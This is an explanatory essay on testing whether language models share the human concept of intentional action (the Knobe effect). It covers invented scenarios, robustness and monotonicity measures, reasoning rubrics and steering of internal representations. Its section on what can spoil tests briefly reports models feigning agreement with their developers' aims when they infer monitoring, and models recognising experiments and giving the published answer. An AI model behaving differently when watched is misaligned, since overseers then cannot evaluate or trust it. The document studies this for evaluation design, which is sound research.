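In one of the paper's examples, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child, who would be the son's biological half-sibling. Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news report on the paper, explains that the case resembles incest but raises different moral considerations. If the mother is the son's partner, for instance, no relatives have sex and the child's biological parents are unrelated. A model that condemns the donation as incest may be reacting only to words usually associated with a taboo.

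The chairman stories can't expose imitation in this way, because a remembered answer and the human concept lead to the same verdict.

Haas and colleagues also stress that a single choice can involve many considerations. Even choosing a restaurant dish may involve animal welfare, price, health and family custom. They propose changing one detail at a time, such as the age of the person affected or the consequences of a mistake, to see whether the model's judgement changes when it should. Testers should also vary the question's format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words.

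No test question can avoid the problem of moral pluralism, the fact that norms differ between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues think the solution may be a global effort to write tests for particular cultures. The German survey found that the Knobe effect also varies within one country. Before researchers can say how a model with "the human concept" should respond to a new story, they have to ask people for their responses and report which people they asked.

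### Six tests for the Knobe effect

The three readings of the Knobe effect need to be more specific before they make different predictions. Suppose that a model with the shared concept is more likely to call a foreseen outcome intentional when the outcome breaks a norm, as people seem to be. An imitator recalls familiar stories or follows the crude rule that bad outcomes are intentional. A model with an inherited blame bias has learned from human text to call an outcome more intentional the more it blames the agent.

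**Unfamiliar norms.** Researchers could test a model with an invented board game in which nobody may put a green piece next to a red one. Mia moves her green piece to reach the exit, knowing that it will end up beside a red one and not caring. In a second version, she makes the same move, but the rules require green pieces to stand next to red ones. Nobody is hurt in either version. A model with the shared concept should say that Mia intentionally broke the rule in the first version but did not intentionally follow it in the second, as the results with young children suggest people would. The crude rule gives no clear answer. A model with a blame bias should judge the two versions differently only to the extent that it blames Mia, so researchers should also ask how much blame she deserves.

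**Good outcomes that break a norm.** Knobe's story about the racial law separates breaking a norm from doing harm, but it has been in print for years, so models may have seen it in training. A new version could be set in a town that forbids sheltering refugees. In one case, a shopkeeper puts up an awning to shade her fruit, which lets refugees sleep under it and breaks the rule. In the other, she takes an awning down to display the fruit better, which complies with the rule and leaves the refugees in the rain. She knows about these effects in both cases but doesn't care about the refugees or the rule. If people judge these cases as they judged Knobe's, the shared concept predicts the judgment that she broke the rule intentionally but didn't comply with it intentionally. The crude rule and the blame bias both predict the reverse, because complying harms the refugees.

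An imitator might still give the human answer by reacting to the word "break". Because breaking a record violates no norm, researchers could check for this by adding a case in which a runner knows she will break a record and doesn't care.

**Other mental-state words.** In Knobe's follow-up experiment, the gap between harm and help was much smaller when the question was about the chairman's intention. A model with the human concept should show a similar drop. An imitator that answers "yes" whenever the case involves harm would show the same gap with "intended", "knew" and "decided". This test is less useful for detecting a blame bias, because a wish to blame could also affect people's answers about knowledge and decisions, and a model could learn that pattern from their answers.

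**"Knowingly" or "intentionally".** Guglielmo and Malle's objection to yes-or-no questions also applies to models. A researcher could let the model choose either word, both or neither. A model that shares our concept should choose both words for the chairman's harm and only "knowingly" for his help. A model with a blame bias should switch from "intentionally" to "knowingly" as the chairman becomes less blameworthy, even if what he knows and wants stays the same. An imitator's choice may depend on which phrase is more common or comes first. The human evidence is divided, so a model that prefers "knowingly" for the harm could still have our concept.

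One test is to change details that shouldn't affect whether the harm was intentional. Renaming the company should change the model's answer only if the model is imitating. Making the chairman a generous hospital donor is more informative. It doesn't change what he knows about the programme or how he feels about the environment, but it may make him seem less blameworthy. If the model then calls the same harm less intentional, that is evidence of a blame bias.

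If researchers could weaken a model's representation of blame without disturbing anything else, a model with a blame bias should become less inclined to call the chairman's harm intentional. A model with the shared concept should blame him less but still say that he acted intentionally. Weakening the representation of norm violation would be less decisive. Without a broken norm there may be nothing to blame him for, so a model with either the bias or the shared concept should become less inclined to call the harm intentional.

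| Test | Shared concept | Imitation | Inherited blame bias | Run on models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, harmless norm | Breaking it is intentional, following it is not | Little or no consistent gap | Gap only if the model blames the rule-breaker | None found |
| Good outcome that breaks a norm | Breaking the norm is intentional | Complying is intentional, if the model follows the crude rule | Complying is intentional | None found for intention; a related test of actions |
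| "Knew", "intended", "decided" | Gap varies by word as it does in people | Same gap for every word | Gap varies with blame | None found |
| "Knowingly" or "intentionally" | Both for harm, only "knowingly" for help | Depends on wording and order | "Intentionally" only when blame is high | None found |
| Irrelevant changes | Same answers | Answers may change | Answers change only if blame does | Partly, by rewording and renaming |
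| Less blame inside the model | Blame falls, intention stays | No consistent effect | Both fall | Not for blame; only whole layers |

Liu and colleagues made the simplest irrelevant changes to Knobe's stories, rewording them and removing the names, and the models' answers still mostly matched people's. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* kept the question fixed, with good reason, since small changes in wording also affect people's answers. But its results therefore can't show how a model would respond if the question used "knew" or "decided".

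*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a related test of actions, using scenarios in which following a written approval rule harms someone who isn't present. When models reasoned about the stakes before choosing, OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B moved towards following the rule, even though this caused the harm, while Llama-3.1 moved towards contacting the person who could give approval. These models evidently don't just choose whatever avoids harm, but nobody asked them whether breaking the rule would have been intentional.

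The same study has two features worth copying. Each scenario has a matching version without the pressure to do wrong, and each model is also directly ordered to take the wrong option, which shows whether the test can detect that choice. A Knobe experiment could similarly include easy cases, such as a man who throws a brick through a window and a man who trips and breaks one.

### Answers that should stay the same

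Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested whether irrelevant material changes which moral features models identify. They used 1,000 short moral cases, written by GPT-5.4, on topics ranging from family life to the treatment of outsiders. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each case. The models repeated the task after the researchers added irrelevant details to the case, put an unrelated emotional story before it, or placed it after an unrelated chat.

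To compare two lists, the researchers used a program that turns text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Each feature in one list is scored against its closest match in the other, with a score of 1 if the two point in the same direction. The average of these scores is the similarity of the lists. Lists from unrelated cases had an average similarity of 0.61. The similarity between lists with and without distractions averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. A much smaller model sometimes scored no better than 0.61, so the measure can detect failure.

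That is encouraging, because an earlier study by Kilov and others found that several models did worse than people at finding the relevant features of cluttered stories. But the new measure could miss a serious change. Suppose a model lists ten features, then keeps nine exactly the same and replaces the most important one with something that scores only 0.61. The average is still (9 × 1 + 0.61) / 10 ≈ 0.96. The number of features also changed in most comparisons, and Kilov and colleagues accept that some of these changes may have been moral.

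They also point out that a model could pass by giving the same generic list every time. Two lists can also match while the verdicts differ. For example, a model might mention the environmental damage and the chairman's indifference in every version of the story, yet give different verdicts on whether he acted intentionally.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* examines choices instead of lists. It defines four conditions that a coherent set of choices should meet:

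- Stability means that rewording a situation doesn't change the choice.
- Monotonicity means that as the stakes rise, choices may shift in one direction but not back and forth.
- Decisiveness means that repeated runs give the same choice rather than splitting evenly.
- Pareto viability means that the model doesn't pick an option when everyone affected prefers another one that is also permitted.

Arno Libert, Derck Prinzhorn and Daan Henselmans tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors a chemical plant and detects a leak, but its instructions are to wait for a legal review. The researchers wrote five versions of each situation at five levels of seriousness and ran each combination 100 times.

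No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. At one level of seriousness, rewording alone shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking an action by 99 percentage points. Success in one job didn't predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 overall for the chemical leak but 0.21 when a bank's customer asked about data policies. Three jobs are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that one version of one story is a poor basis for judging a model.

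Researchers could easily test monotonicity with the chairman story by describing five levels of damage, each worse than the last, and recording how often a model calls the damage intentional. Before a correction for chance, the score is the net change from the first level to the last, divided by the sum of all the rises and falls between levels. If the shares are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the score is 80/80 = 1. If they are 20%, 80%, 40%, 90% and 60%, it is 40/180 ≈ 0.22. People might call worse harm more intentional, as they did in the mayor story, or they might treat all harm alike, but neither pattern would explain shares that repeatedly rise and fall.

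However, a model that followed the crude rule "bad outcomes are intentional" would pass this test perfectly, and its answers would be stable and decisive too. Failing these tests is therefore much stronger evidence against a model's having the concept than passing them is for it. A model can even score low on decisiveness because it closely matches people. At one level of seriousness, decisiveness is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs with a given answer. A model that said "yes" to the harm story in 82% of runs, like the people in the park, would score only 0.41, while GPT-4, which always said "yes", would score 1.

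Libert and colleagues see two possible explanations for the unstable choices. The model may have a settled policy that the wording sometimes obscures, which would make the failure one of performance, or it may have no settled policy at all. Their results fit both explanations, and choosing between them requires evidence about how a model reaches its answers.

### Marking the reasoning

What models write before they answer can also provide such evidence. *MoReBench (2025)* introduced the test that Zhu and Lazar later reanalysed. The test contains 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for marking models' reasoning about them. Fifty-three experts wrote the criteria and weighted each from −3, for a serious fault, to +3, for something essential. Another language model then judged which criteria each piece of reasoning met.

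The test rewards reasoning rather than a particular verdict. When experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 dilemmas, the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such a test would suit the chairman case, where a marker shouldn't assume that either answer is right. The marker might check whether the model separates what the chairman knew from what he wanted, and whether it explains why harm and help deserve different answers, if it thinks they do.

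Across 14 models, the reasoning met 81% of the checklist points about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Zhu and Lazar's criticisms of the checklists apply to these figures too. The facsimile problem also affects written reasoning as much as verdicts, because philosophers have published many explanations of why the chairman acted intentionally, and a model can imitate them.

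### Changing blame inside the model

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* gets closer to the causes of a model's answers by examining its internal states. Chenxiao Yu, Bowen Yi and colleagues studied the base and fine-tuned versions of seven models. To find how a model represents care, for example, they averaged its internal states after it read scenarios about care, then subtracted the average for other scenarios. The difference is called a direction, a pattern they could then look for in the model's internal states when it read new text.

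They then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven base models, the directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity each helped identify posts about that concern. Every direction scored a post about the relevant concern above another post more than 55% of the time, where chance would be 50%, but the separation was often modest. Fine-tuning strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others. For instance, it strengthened the one for care in Llama-3.1-8B and weakened all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

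Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models in which the Knobe effect barely appeared before fine-tuning. Its base version evidently has some moral information, so its flat ratings can't be due to a complete lack of it. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to use that information when it answers questions about intention.

Yu, Yi and colleagues also changed the models' states as they answered a moral questionnaire. If h is the state and v the direction, the new state is:

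h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concern and a negative one weakens it. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers moved roughly in proportion to α. This is good evidence that the directions affect moral answers, though answers to questions about care are easy to shift with a direction built from stories about care.

The same method could test the blame bias, provided that the direction for blame didn't also contain intention. Most stories about blameworthy people involve someone who meant to do wrong, so researchers could compare a driver who hits a cyclist while texting with one who hits a cyclist because a branch falls on the car. Neither driver means to hit the cyclist, but only the first is to blame. Researchers could then subtract the resulting direction while a model reads about the chairman, and ask about both blame and intention. They could also ask about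 the man who throws a brick through a window. If the model no longer called even that intentional, the subtraction would have removed more than its tendency to blame.

The closest experiment so far is in *Sparks of Rationality (2026)*, which steered the model Qwen3 towards disgust. The model's judgments of wrongdoing became harsher, but they were still harshest for the acts it rated most harmful. So researchers can change how severely a model judges people without destroying its sensitivity to harm. They haven't yet used steering to test whether a model that judges someone more harshly also rates that person's act as more intentional.

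### What can spoil the tests

A story is new to a model only if the training data contained nothing much like it, which outsiders usually can't check. It also stops being new once researchers publish it. The sperm-donation case is now in *Nature*, so future models may learn both the question and the answer. The *MoReBench* team plans to keep half of its dilemmas private for this reason.

Comparing models built from the same base model avoids part of the problem. Reblitz-Richardson tested two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, one from Meta and one from the research institute Ai2. Only Meta's version acted against its own moral judgement more often under pressure. Both versions were pretrained on the same text, so the difference must come from the later training. Ai2's model is also available at several stages of fine-tuning, so researchers could look for the Knobe effect before and after the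 stage that trains the model on preferences between answers.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the source of Knobe's stories every time Liu and colleagues asked. Reblitz-Richardson cites research in which models pretended to share their developers' aims when they inferred that someone was monitoring them. A model that recognises a psychology experiment might give the published result instead of the answer it would give elsewhere. Researchers could hide the question in ordinary work, for example by asking the model to complete an insurance form with a box for whether the damage was intentional.

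A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what caused its answer. In *MoReBench*, models with better reasoning didn't reliably give better final answers. The correlation between the two was 0.47 with a correction for length and 0.21 without it, and with so few models neither was statistically significant. For commercial models, the "reasoning" was usually a summary of the model's original reasoning.

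The reasoning can still affect what a model does. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, reasoning about the stakes brought two models' actions closer to their own moral judgements than an equally long task with no moral content did. To test whether a stated reason affects the chairman verdict, researchers could delete the mention of environmental harm from a model's written reasoning, let the model continue from there, and check whether its verdict is still that the chairman acted intentionally.
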